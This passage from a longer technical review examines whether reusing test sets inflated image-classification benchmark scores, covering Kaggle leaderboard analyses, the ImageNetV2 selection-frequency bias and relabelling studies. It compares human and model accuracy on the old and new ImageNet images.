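MNIST is only one dataset, and an unusually easy one. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where organisations post data and people compete to predict the hidden labels. Kaggle divides each test set into a public and a private part, normally at random. Entrants submit predictions for the whole test set without knowing which examples are in which part. They see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. The public part is therefore a reused test set, and the private part is a fresh one from the same distribution.

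The team chose popular competitions with at least 1,000 submissions and looked most closely at the 34 that Kaggle scored by accuracy. The largest of these had 35,247 submissions. In all but one of the 34, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed nearly equal. If entrants had overfitted heavily, public accuracy would have kept rising while private accuracy levelled off.

Roelofs and colleagues also averaged the difference between public and private accuracy over all submissions to each competition. In 29 competitions the average was within about 2 points of zero, and roughly as many averages were positive as negative. The other five competitions had larger gaps, but each had a flaw that could explain its gap. One was not split randomly, and another used brain recordings from only seven people. In the remaining three, either the public or the private part had only 90 to 209 examples.

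The best submissions showed some signs of overfitting. In a competition to predict customers' purchases, public accuracy was about 1 point higher than private accuracy among the top 10% of submissions. In a speech recognition competition, private accuracy was higher by about the same amount.

A more sensitive test gave a less clear result. For each submission, the researchers calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. In most of the largest competitions, gaps that a random split would rarely produce were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. They were least common among each competing team's first submissions. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern. However, the test treats submissions as independent although many are close copies of each other, and with 200,000 test examples it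 can detect gaps too small to matter.

The remaining 86 competitions used measures other than accuracy and showed a similar overall picture, although the available data did not allow error bars. Kaggle is also an imperfect stand-in for ImageNet, because entrants know that the private score will decide the result and so have a reason not to tune their models to the public one. Competitions also end at a deadline, whereas researchers have been scoring models on the same ImageNet images since 2012.

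Individual teams can still overfit. In a competition on Higgs boson data, the team that led the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score.

The risk is greater when the test set is small. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) describes an entry to a challenge whose public score depended on only 103 images. Changes that raised the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to help on the private images too, but smaller gains did not carry over. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, which the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets both meet.

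Researchers who rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a language benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, also found no evidence of overfitting from reuse.

### Why reuse did so little damage

The worst-case formula allows errors of tens of points after 1,000 adaptively chosen models, but the effects in these experiments were mostly a point or less. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this difference, and more than one may be right.

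Blum and Hardt suggest that people use scores in a way that leaks little information. Under the Ladder, their scoring rule for competitions, organisers announce a new model's score only if it beats the best earlier score by more than a set margin, and they round it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise they repeat the old best score. With a margin of one percentage point, the announced score can change only about 100 times, however many models people submit, so entrants learn little about the hidden labels. For $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the error in the best announced score is of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which grows very slowly with $k$. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the dependence on $n$ from $1/n^{1/3}$ to $1/n^{0.4}$ with a randomised version.

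Researchers who ask only whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. The field probably treats published results this way, since few people build on a model that failed to improve on earlier ones. The description fits private development less well, because developers can see the exact score of every variant.

Blum and Hardt offer this as an intuition and did not measure how researchers behave. The guarantee is also too loose to explain effects below one point by itself, because for 1,000 models and 10,000 images the formula gives about 12 points before constant factors.

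Similarity between models may also limit the harm from reusing a test set. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models, counting two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. On average, a pair agreed on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made unrelated mistakes. When models make the same mistakes, the chance selection of test images raises or lowers their scores together, so picking the model with the highest score does less harm. Later work also uses this similarity to explain the linear trend.

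The team then calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. For models of typical accuracy that were fixed in advance, the standard method gives 257,397. Accounting for the similarity between models raises this about fourfold. If we also assume that some images are easy for every model and that the models make independent mistakes on the rest, the number rises to about 100 million. For CIFAR-10 networks from an automated search for better designs, accounting for similarity raised the number of testable models by a factor of 10 to 12 without this assumption.

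These gains are of limited use, because 257,397 models is already a lot and the main danger comes from models that depend on earlier scores. To cover those models, the calculation has to include every model a researcher might have built after every possible series of scores. An exact score on 50,000 images can take 50,001 values, so the first two scores have about 2.5 billion possible combinations, and each could lead to a different third model. Mania and colleagues prove a better bound for this adaptive case, but it applies only if a fairly small set of models resembles all the possible ones closely enough. They did not show that this holds for the way researchers work.

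Having many classes may also protect against overfitting. In a two-class task, learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer, but with 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that with $m$ classes, $n$ test examples and $k$ submissions, the worst-case overfitting is of order $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as $k$ is small compared with $n/m$. In this range, an attacker needs about $m$ times as many submissions to overfit by the same amount. For larger $k$, a term of order $k/n$ dominates. The range is narrow on ImageNet, where $n/m$ is only 50.

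The proof also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the labels, but anyone with a decent ImageNet model can narrow most images down to a few plausible labels. Feldman and colleagues used this in their strongest attack, which took a model with about 75% accuracy and chose only among its top few guesses for each image. Choosing between the top two effectively makes the task a two-class problem. The best attack inflated accuracy by about 3 points after 5,000 submissions, while $\sqrt{k/n}$ for these numbers is 32 points.

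Having many classes therefore probably helps on ImageNet, but it cannot be the main explanation everywhere, because CIFAR-10 and MNIST have only ten classes. Forty of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a measure normally used for two-class tasks, and most of these also showed little overfitting.

### Why rankings last longer than scores

Yadav and Bottou point out that comparing two models on the same images is more reliable than estimating the accuracy of either one. Suppose that on 10,000 images one model makes 200 mistakes and another makes 170. Both get the same 160 images wrong, the first alone gets another 40 wrong, and the second alone gets another 10 wrong. The shared mistakes don't affect the comparison, so we can conclude with 95% confidence that the second model is better, even if this is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the 95% interval for the first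 model's error rate runs from 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes the second model's 1.7%.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, discusses the common complaint that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time, so that scores misrepresent what models can do. On the new test sets for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST, model rankings changed much less than scores did. But stable rankings are only weak evidence that the old scores were accurate, since reuse could have inflated all of them together.

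### Could reuse have cost every model the same?

Models that make the same mistakes could also share an unearned advantage on the old test set, so their similarity makes such a common penalty more plausible.

The Kaggle results are evidence against a large effect from reusing test sets. The average differences between public and private accuracy centre on zero, whereas they would centre on a positive number if reuse inflated all public scores. The scatter between competitions could obscure an effect of a few tenths of a point, but not one of 8 or 11 points.

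On MNIST every model did lose accuracy, by up to 0.41 points. MNIST models make so few mistakes that comparing these losses directly with those on CIFAR-10 would be misleading. Adaptive overfitting depends on chance variation in scores, so it is fairer to measure each loss against that variation. The largest MNIST loss, for the network with one hidden layer, is about 3.3 times the standard error of its official score. A loss of 3.3 standard errors would be 0.8 points for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, which lost 8.3, and 0.6 points for ResNet-152 on ImageNet, which lost 11.3. Even these estimates may overstate the effect of reuse, because they attribute the whole MNIST loss to it.

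Inflating a score by 11 points with the attack by Feldman and colleagues would take roughly 70,000 submissions, all designed to extract labels, if the attack's effect grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Researchers may have run that many evaluations on ImageNet, but they were trying to build better classifiers rather than extract labels.

The cross-validation experiments of Recht and colleagues also showed no sign of a common penalty, though a penalty of around one point on either benchmark is still possible. The rest of the loss must come mainly from differences between the old images and the new ones.

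## 2020: how noisy matching made ImageNetV2 harder

Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new ImageNet images on selection frequency, which strongly predicts whether models classify an image correctly. In the new set, they found that accuracy on images with a selection frequency between 0.4 and 0.6 was about 20 points below the set's average. The large difference between the old and new images was therefore puzzling. If both sets really had the same mix of frequencies, selection frequency could not explain why models did worse on the new one.

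In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued that random error in the workers' votes made the new images harder than the old ones, even though the two sets appeared equally hard based on those votes. They attributed about 70% of the accuracy loss to this error.

### Equal votes, unequal images

Engstrom and colleagues compare the matching to repeating a drug trial for an age-linked disease, where the new patients' ages must match those in the original trial for the results to be comparable. Selection frequency corresponds to age, but Recht and colleagues had to estimate it for each image from about ten votes, while a doctor can look up a patient's age.

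An image's *true* selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Its *measured* selection frequency is the share who selected it among the ten or so who saw it. For any one image, the measured value is too high about as often as it is too low, so it is an unbiased estimate. But researchers introduce bias when they choose images by their measured values.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 Flickr candidates contains 900 images with a true selection frequency of 0.5 and 100 with a true selection frequency of 0.8, and ten workers vote on each image. About 40 of the weaker images will get exactly eight votes by luck, as will about 30 of the better ones, so the images with eight votes have an average true frequency of only 0.63. Suppose the ImageNet pool has the opposite mix, with 900 images at 0.8 and 100 at 0.5. About 272 of the better images and four of the weaker ones will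 get eight votes, and their average true frequency is 0.80. Replacing an ImageNet image that got eight votes with a Flickr image that also got eight votes will therefore usually give a harder image.

Bayes' rule gives the general form. For an image from pool $i$ with measured frequency $\hat{s}$, the probability density of its true frequency $s$ is

$$p_i(s \mid \hat{s}) = \frac{p_i(s)\; p(\hat{s} \mid s)}{p_i(\hat{s})}$$

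The term $p(\hat{s} \mid s)$ describes the random variation in the votes and is the same for both pools. The term $p_i(s)$ is the distribution of true frequencies in pool $i$. It differs between the pools because ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the unclear pictures, while the Flickr candidates were raw search results.

Engstrom and colleagues also use coins to explain the problem. If you flip each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keep those that land heads every time, you can't tell them from coins rigged to always land heads unless you flip them again. Similarly, Recht and colleagues could not detect the poor match from the same votes they had used for matching, so the averages of 0.71 for the old images and 0.73 for the new ones were no evidence that the match was good.

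The wide bins could have caused a separate error. In the lowest bin, for example, ImageNet images might cluster around 0.15 and Flickr images around 0.10. Engstrom and colleagues thought this had little effect on average, because the measured averages of the two sets were so close.

### A toy model of the matching

Engstrom and colleagues built a simple model to see how the error depends on the number of votes. They assumed that the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, with parameters $(\alpha, \beta)$ for Flickr and $(\alpha+1, \beta)$ for ImageNet. The extra 1 shifts ImageNet towards higher frequencies. Each image gets $n$ votes, and a Flickr candidate enters the new set with a probability proportional to the share of ImageNet images with its vote count divided by the share of Flickr images with that count.

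With these distributions, the ratio for a candidate with $k$ votes is proportional to $k + \alpha$. A candidate with true frequency $s$ gets $ns$ votes on average, so its chance of entering the set is proportional to $ns + \alpha$. Under perfect matching, the chance would be proportional to $s$. The added $\alpha$ is the same for every candidate, so it matters most for images that few people would select.

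A candidate with a true frequency of 0.8 should be four times as likely to enter as one with 0.2. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten votes, it is only $(8+2)/(2+2) = 2.5$ times as likely. With 40 votes, the ratio rises to $(32+2)/(8+2) = 3.4$.

The true frequencies in the finished set then follow a mixture of the two original distributions:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

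With no votes at all, the set is simply a random sample from Flickr. More votes bring it closer to ImageNet, but no finite number gets it all the way there. For $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the Flickr pool has an average true frequency of 0.5 and ImageNet has 0.6, which gives these results:

| Votes per image | Weight on ImageNet | Weight on Flickr | Average true frequency of the matched set |
|---|---|---|---|
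| 10 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 0.571 |
| 40 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.591 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

In every row, the votes used for the matching would average 0.6. Reducing the Flickr weight to 1% would take 396 votes per image. These distributions are only an illustration, and Engstrom and colleagues used a more flexible model to estimate the real effect.

### Forty new votes per image

If the explanation is right, new votes should give ImageNetV2 lower selection frequencies than ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues collected these votes for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set, reusing the earlier team's code and instructions. Each grid of 48 pictures held ten images from each test set, 22 Flickr candidates and six control images from other classes. Forty workers judged each image, in four batches spread over a week.

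The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, each with a margin of 0.1 points. ImageNetV2 was therefore 4.5 points lower, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured it as 2 points higher, at 73% compared with 71% for ImageNet.

Both averages were also well above the old ones, probably because Engstrom and colleagues ran the task differently. They paid about twice as much per grid, put the images in random order for each worker, and accepted only workers with approval rates of at least 95% on earlier tasks. Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2013), whom they cite, found that 2.6% of workers who met this approval requirement failed a test of attention, compared with 33.9% of workers who didn't meet it.

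Workers could not tell which test set an image came from, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally. But the two experiments differed in several ways, so Engstrom and colleagues went back to the original votes.

### Three checks on the original votes

They first repeated the matching with fewer votes. Before any matching, average model accuracy on the Flickr candidates was 20.8 points lower than on ImageNet. Weighting the candidates to match ImageNet on five votes per image reduced this gap to about 14 points, and ten votes reduced it to about 12. The gap was still shrinking at ten votes, which suggests more votes would have reduced it further.

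For the second check, they used five of the votes on each candidate to build a matched set and set the rest aside. The new set's average selection frequency was 0.71, the same as ImageNet's, when measured with the votes used for matching, but 0.69 when measured with the votes set aside.

The third check changed the candidate pool but kept the matching procedure the same. Engstrom and colleagues set aside four workers' votes on each image and made an easier pool from the candidates that at least two of those workers had selected. They then matched both this pool and the full pool to ImageNet, using five other votes per image. The two resulting sets had measured selection frequencies within 0.2 points of each other, but models scored about 3 points higher on the set from the easier pool than on the set from the full pool, where accuracy was about 62%.

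This is the most telling of the three results. If votes depend only on an image's true selection frequency and chance, the extra filter changes how many images there are at each true frequency, but not what those images are like. Perfect matching would then have produced equally hard sets from both pools, so the 3-point difference must come from noise in the matching.

All three checks are consistent with the explanation, but they cannot measure how much of the 11.7-point loss it accounts for. In the published version, Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that the original data contain too few votes per image for a proper estimate. They used the 40 new votes instead.

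### Splitting the accuracy gap

Let $A$ stand for a model's accuracy, $S$ for the original ImageNet images, $S'$ for the ImageNetV2 images, and $\mathcal{D}'$ for the distribution behind ImageNetV2. Engstrom and colleagues add a hypothetical distribution, $\mathcal{D}'|s$, which contains the same kinds of images as $\mathcal{D}'$ but has ImageNet's mix of true selection frequencies. The drop in accuracy then has three parts:

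$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_{\mathcal{D}'|s})}_{\text{remainder}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal{D}'|s} - A_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{selection gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{\mathcal{D}'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The selection gap is the accuracy that models would gain on the new images if the matching had worked perfectly, and the remainder is the accuracy they would still lose.

As a simplified example, suppose a model gets 75% of clear images right and 45% of unclear ones, and 60% of ImageNetV2 images are clear. Its accuracy on the new set is $0.6 \times 75 + 0.4 \times 45 = 63\%$. If 80% of ImageNet images are clear, giving ImageNetV2 the same mix would raise this to $0.8 \times 75 + 0.2 \times 45 = 69\%$. If the model's accuracy on ImageNet is 73%, the total drop is 10 points, of which 6 are the selection gap and 4 are the remainder.

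Engstrom and colleagues treat the sampling error as zero and estimate that having only 10,000 images adds no more than 0.1 points of uncertainty. That looks too small, since the usual formula gives about 0.9 points for a model with 65% accuracy. An error of 0.9 points is small compared with the full drop of 11.7 points, but less so compared with the remaining 3 or 4 points.

### From 11.7 points to 3.6

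The real calculation uses a continuous range of selection frequencies instead of two groups. For each value of $s$, it takes the model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 images with that true frequency and weights it by how common the value is in ImageNet:

$$A_{\mathcal{D}'|s} = \int_0^1 \Pr_{\mathcal{D}'}[\text{correct} \mid s]\; p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)\, ds$$

Nobody can observe $s$, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated this quantity in three ways.

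The simplest method is direct reweighting, which treats the frequency measured from 40 votes as the true one. The researchers sorted the images into 41 groups, from zero votes to 40, computed accuracy on the ImageNetV2 images in each group, and averaged the results, weighting each group by its share of ImageNet's images. This raised accuracy on the new set by 6.0 points on average and left a gap of 5.7 points. The method needs enough images in each group to measure accuracy reliably. There seem to have been enough, since halving the number of images hardly changed the result.

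Direct reweighting also matches on noisy votes, so it has the same bias as the procedure it is meant to correct, only with 40 votes instead of ten. The estimated gap fell from 8.5 points with five of the new votes to 7.3 with ten and 5.7 with all 40, so even 5.7 is probably too high.

The second method estimates how much further the gap would fall with unlimited votes. It uses the jackknife, a standard statistical technique that leaves out each vote in turn, recalculates the result from the other 39 and averages the 40 answers. If $\hat\theta_n$ is the estimate from all $n$ votes and $\bar\theta_{n-1}$ is the average of the estimates with one vote left out, the estimated bias is

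$$(n-1)\,(\bar\theta_{n-1} - \hat\theta_n)$$

Subtracting this bias reduced the gap from 5.7 to 4.6 points. Leaving out a single vote changed the gap by only about 0.03 points, and the jackknife multiplied that change by 39 to get the correction. Multiplying by this much is justified only if the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ and the small change is not mostly noise. A plot of the estimates against $1/n$ was nearly straight, but it steepened slightly as the number of votes grew, so the jackknife probably corrects too little.

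The third method models the true frequencies directly. Engstrom and colleagues assumed that the true frequencies in each test set follow a blend of three beta distributions, and that each vote on an image is independently a yes with probability equal to the image's true frequency. They chose the blends that made the observed votes most likely. They then fitted a smooth curve relating a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 to true frequency, and combined it with ImageNet's blend in the integral above. The remaining gap was 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

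| Method | Remaining gap (points) | Share of the drop explained | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 | – | – |
| Direct reweighting | 5.7 | 51% | 40 votes give the true selection frequency |
| Jackknife | 4.6 | 61% | The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ |
| Parametric model | 3.6 ± 1.5 | 69% | The assumed curves fit, and workers are interchangeable |

The 3.6-point figure depends on the most assumptions. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the fit with more than four times as many parameters and, separately, with fewer workers, and got similar results each time. They also resampled the images to compute a confidence interval for each model, but resampling cannot detect an error in the assumed curves. The claim that noisy matching caused about half of the drop is safer because it relies only on the first method.

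The original votes give some support to a correction of this size. Going from no votes to ten reduced the gap by 8.6 points in the original data, which started with the unfiltered Flickr pool, and by 4.4 points in the new data, which started with ImageNetV2. If the full correction in the original data were also about twice the parametric model's 8.1 points, it would reduce the gap from 20.8 points to 4.6. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows that the two sets of votes are compatible.

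They may seem less compatible on selection frequency itself, where the set-aside votes showed a difference of about 2 points and the new votes showed 4.5. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the average can mislead. If half of the original workers had ticked nothing, the difference between the averages would be half as large, but the images and the accuracy correction needed would be the same.

### What happens to the straight line

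Engstrom and colleagues tested more than 100 networks, with original accuracies from 63% to 85%. Before the correction, the weakest network lost 14.8 points on ImageNetV2 and the strongest lost 10.4. The line fitted to all the networks had a slope of 1.13 ± 0.05, close to the 1.11 Recht and colleagues found.

After the correction, the models still fell along a straight line, but its slope was 1.01 ± 0.09. Weak and strong models now lost about the same number of points. The steeper original slope may therefore reflect the extra unclear images in ImageNetV2, which lowered the accuracy of weak models more than that of strong ones.

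A slope above 1 was evidence that overfitting from test set reuse does not grow as models improve. The corrected interval for the ImageNet slope runs from 0.92 to 1.10, which includes 1, so ImageNet no longer provides clear evidence of this. The correction does not affect the slope for CIFAR-10, whose replication did not involve matching on votes, or the results from Kaggle, MNIST and cross-validation.

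Any inflation of the old scores from reusing the old test set is part of the drop that remains after the correction. Reuse can therefore explain at most about 3.6 points of the drop, or 5.1 at the top of the interval, unless the new images were otherwise easier than the old ones.

### What the remaining points may contain

Some of the remaining gap may come from bias that the correction missed. The parametric model assumes that all workers are alike, but some people tick many more boxes than others whatever the picture shows. These habits add noise to the votes, and Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for them would explain more of the gap.

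Another possible cause is that the two sets of images went through different numbers of filters. Workers approved the ImageNet images when the dataset was built, and Recht and colleagues had new workers judge them years later. ImageNetV2 images only had to satisfy the later workers. Suppose the original workers tended to reject images of partly hidden objects and the later ones accepted them. An ImageNet image and an ImageNetV2 image could then have the same selection frequency today, even though the original workers would have rejected the ImageNetV2 image. More votes from current workers would not remove this difference, and nobody can ask the original workers to judge the new images.

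The rest of the accuracy drop could be sampling error, adaptive overfitting or some other change in the images. Engstrom and colleagues could not separate these causes without knowing a model's true accuracy on the original distribution.

### What selection frequency cannot explain

The analysis statistically explains most of the drop, but it does not identify what makes the extra images hard. A low selection frequency can come from the picture, the class or a misread definition. Any of these could lower a model's accuracy, and reweighting by selection frequency adjusts for all of them together. To find the cause, researchers would have to measure or change such properties one at a time.

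Selection frequency is also an imperfect predictor of how difficult a class is for a model. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* compared selection frequency with difficulty for a ResNet-50, class by class. Classes that people selected readily were generally easier for the network too, but some classes were clear exceptions.

Researchers also disagree about what the correction means for the models. On one view, the replication made its test harder by accident, so much of the drop does not reflect a weakness in the models. ImageNetV2's creators have continued to treat it as a fair test. Three of the four co-wrote a larger comparison of models, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which used ImageNetV2 as an example of a natural shift without citing the reanalysis. They argued that an ideal classifier should have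 no substantial gap between the two test sets, because reviewers had checked the labels and people score about equally well on both.

The two positions are compatible. Noisy matching can explain why ImageNetV2 contains more images that workers hesitate over, and misclassifying those images can still be a failure of the models. But the reanalysis undermines the idea that models lost 11 or 12 points on images that were equally clear to the workers.

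### Advice for future replications

Engstrom and colleagues recommend writing down a statistical model of the whole collection process, including the noise in every measurement, before trusting a match. Their toy model takes only a few lines of algebra, and it predicts both the direction of the bias and that the bias would not show up in the original votes. They point out that similar problems are known in ecology and in research on cause and effect.

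Their checks also suggest that a team matching images on votes should set some votes aside and use them only to test whether the match worked. This test can reveal the bias without removing it. Collecting more votes per image reduces the bias, and so does having a separate group of workers remove poor candidates first, because the pool then resembles the original dataset more closely before matching begins.

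Teams can also repeat an analysis with fewer votes and see whether the result changes. On ImageNetV2, reducing the number of votes from ten to five widened the gap by almost 2 points. *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, which several of the same researchers wrote, applied this test to its own selection frequencies and found only a small difference, which did not change its conclusions.

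## 2020 to 2025: are the new images harder, or only different?

Models could do worse on new images because the images are harder, so that even a careful person would make more mistakes on them, or because they differ from the training images in ways that confuse a model but not a person. Engstrom and colleagues found that crowd workers select ImageNetV2 images less often than the original ones, which suggests that the new images are harder. But a worker who doesn't select an image in a grid might still name the object correctly after looking carefully, so researchers also measured how accurately people label the old and new images.

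### Nine students and the hardest CIFAR-10 images

Recht and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on CIFAR-10. They suspected that their new test set, CIFAR-10.1, contained some particularly hard images, so they selected the images in each set that the fewest models had classified correctly. They took 500 from the original test set and 115 from CIFAR-10.1, roughly the hardest 5% of each. Nine graduate students from three research groups at UC Berkeley then assigned each image to one of the ten classes. The images came in random order, so the students did not know which set an image belonged to.

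On average, the students correctly labelled 77.2% of the old images and 78.0% of the new ones. Four did better on the old images and five on the new.

The authors called this a preliminary study, and it could easily have missed a real difference. With only 115 new images, one student's two scores could differ by about 8 points by chance, and averaging the nine students' scores removes only part of this variation because they all labelled the same images. The test also covered only a small part of the drop in accuracy. A typical VGG network got about 15% of CIFAR-10.1 wrong, and the 115 images make up less than 6% of the set, so most of its mistakes were on images the students never saw.

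### CIFAR-10.2 and training on new images

Another way to tell whether the new images are harder or only different is to train a network on them. If they are only different, the network should learn to handle them, but if they are harder, it should still do worse on them than on the old ones. When Recht and colleagues tried this, accuracy barely changed, but they had few new images to add.

*Harder or Different?* (Lu, Nott and colleagues, 2020) introduced a second replica of CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10.2. *Understanding the Behavior of DNNs on Replicated Datasets* (Anzaku, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives its size as 10,000 images, five times that of CIFAR-10.1. With a set this large, researchers can train one network on new images and another on the same number of old ones, then test both on held-out images of each kind. If the new images are only different, each network should do best on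 the kind it was trained on. If the new images are harder, both networks should do worse on them. As a further check, researchers can test models that never trained on CIFAR-10, such as ImageNet networks applied to it directly.

### Pictures with more than one right answer

Comparing people with models is more complicated on ImageNet, because top-1 accuracy counts many reasonable answers as mistakes. One validation image is labelled "picket fence", but the fence is in the background, and the classes "groom", "suit" and "gown" fit the people in front of it. Some classes also overlap. "Tusker" covers any animal with visible tusks, so it fits many pictures labelled "African elephant". "Lakeshore" and "seashore" are separate classes, but in some pictures nobody could tell whether the water is a lake or the sea.

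Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, therefore used *multi-label accuracy*. Each image $x_i$ has a set $Y_i$ of valid labels, and a model's single best guess $f(x_i)$ counts as correct if it is any one of them:

$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) \in Y_i\right]$$

To find the valid labels, three of the authors spent three months reviewing the predictions of 72 models on 40,683 images, about half from ImageNet's validation set and half from the three versions of ImageNetV2. They marked each of 182,597 predictions as right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet images had more than one correct label, and those images had 2.3 on average. The median model scored 8.9 points higher on multi-label accuracy than on top-1 accuracy. The two measures rose together almost in a straight line, so the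 choice between them hardly affects which model looks best.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer and colleagues also relabelled the validation set. Five people judged every proposed label, and a statistical method combined their votes, allowing for each person's estimated error rate. Identifying animals often requires an expert, so for animal images the team counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth vote. The resulting Reassessed Labels, or ReaL, consist of 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no accepted labels.

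These 3,163 images are 6.3% of the validation set. Some may have been unclear to the raters, so this is not a direct count of wrong labels, but it is far above the 0.3% that Russakovsky and colleagues had found. Some groups of classes are worse than others. Shankar and colleagues cite an estimate by Van Horn and colleagues (2015) that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird pictures are mislabeled.

Later work has not settled these problems. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), expert labellers reviewed the mistakes that strong models still made. They merged overlapping classes and reported images with no correct label. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2025) still list wrong labels, ambiguous class definitions, duplicate images and differences between the training and evaluation images. They consider some of these easy to fix and others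 open questions.

### How much of the drop the labels can explain

Wrong labels lower accuracy on both test sets, so they can cause a drop only if they are more common in the new set. Suppose a model never matches a wrong label. Then about 14% of the new labels would have to be wrong to reduce ResNet-152's accuracy from 78.3% to 67.0%, even if every old label were right. This is implausible because Recht and colleagues had inspected all the new images.

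Images with several valid labels are a more promising explanation. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to a larger share of such images in ImageNetV2. Anzaku and colleagues, who include that paper's authors, compared 350 pretrained models on the two sets. The models lost 6 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy, but only 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct, and 78 of them then lost less than one point.

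They also proposed a stricter measure. If an image has three valid labels, a model gets full credit only if its top three guesses are those labels. The measure averages over groups of images with one label, two labels and so on, with equal weight for each group. On this measure, the gap was 0 to 6 points. Part of the reduction in the gap may come from the equal weights, which remove the effect of having more multi-label images in one set than in the other.

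These comparisons are fair only if both sets were relabelled equally generously, since accepting more labels on the new images raises the scores there. This is hard to check because the share of images with several labels depends heavily on the labelling procedure. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports two or more labels for 48% of ImageNetV2 images. The totals published by Beyer and colleagues imply at most 23% for the ImageNet images they kept, but *When does dough become a bagel?* cites human evaluations that found several labels on 40% to 60% of a sample of ImageNet images. Estimates for ImageNet alone range from 18% to 60%, so a difference between two separately relabelled test sets may be weak evidence about the images.

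Shankar and colleagues reduced this problem by having the same three people review both sets. With their labels, every model still lost 5 to 8 points. This is much less than the 11 to 14 points that models lose in top-1 accuracy, but multi-label scoring also raises all scores, so the same proportional increase in errors is a smaller drop in points. That proportional increase looks about the same under both measures. ResNet-152 makes 1.5 times as many top-1 errors on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, and the similar ResNet-50 makes 1.5 times as many multi-label errors.

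### Five trained people on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

The best-known earlier figure for human accuracy on ImageNet came from one person who labelled 1,500 images. Shankar and colleagues wanted to test more people and prepare them better, because few people know all 1,000 classes or can tell 118 dog breeds apart.

Five people, called A to E, practised on validation images that were not part of the final test. They did exercises on dogs, monkeys, insects and other difficult groups, with immediate feedback on each answer. They also wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and consulted a dog show judge with 20 years of experience. For the final test, the team mixed 1,000 random images from ImageNet with 1,000 from ImageNetV2. Each person labelled all 2,000 over 28 days, with access to the guide and 100 training images per class. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but a few images took up to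 40 minutes.

The table shows multi-label accuracy in percent. AdvProp is a network trained partly on adversarial images, and FixRes is one trained partly on a billion Instagram pictures. The last two columns cover only the 590 classes of inanimate objects.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) | Objects, ImageNet | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
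| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
| FixRes (best model) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

No person's accuracy changed by more than a percentage point. The best model scored higher than two of the five people on ImageNet but lower than all five on ImageNetV2. The most informative case is Person A, who scored below the best model on the old images and above it on the new ones, so the small human drops are not just a result of higher initial accuracy.

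People and models also failed on different images. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 wrong, and 19 of these showed objects, such as a cup or a nail. These two sets had only two images in common, both of dogs.

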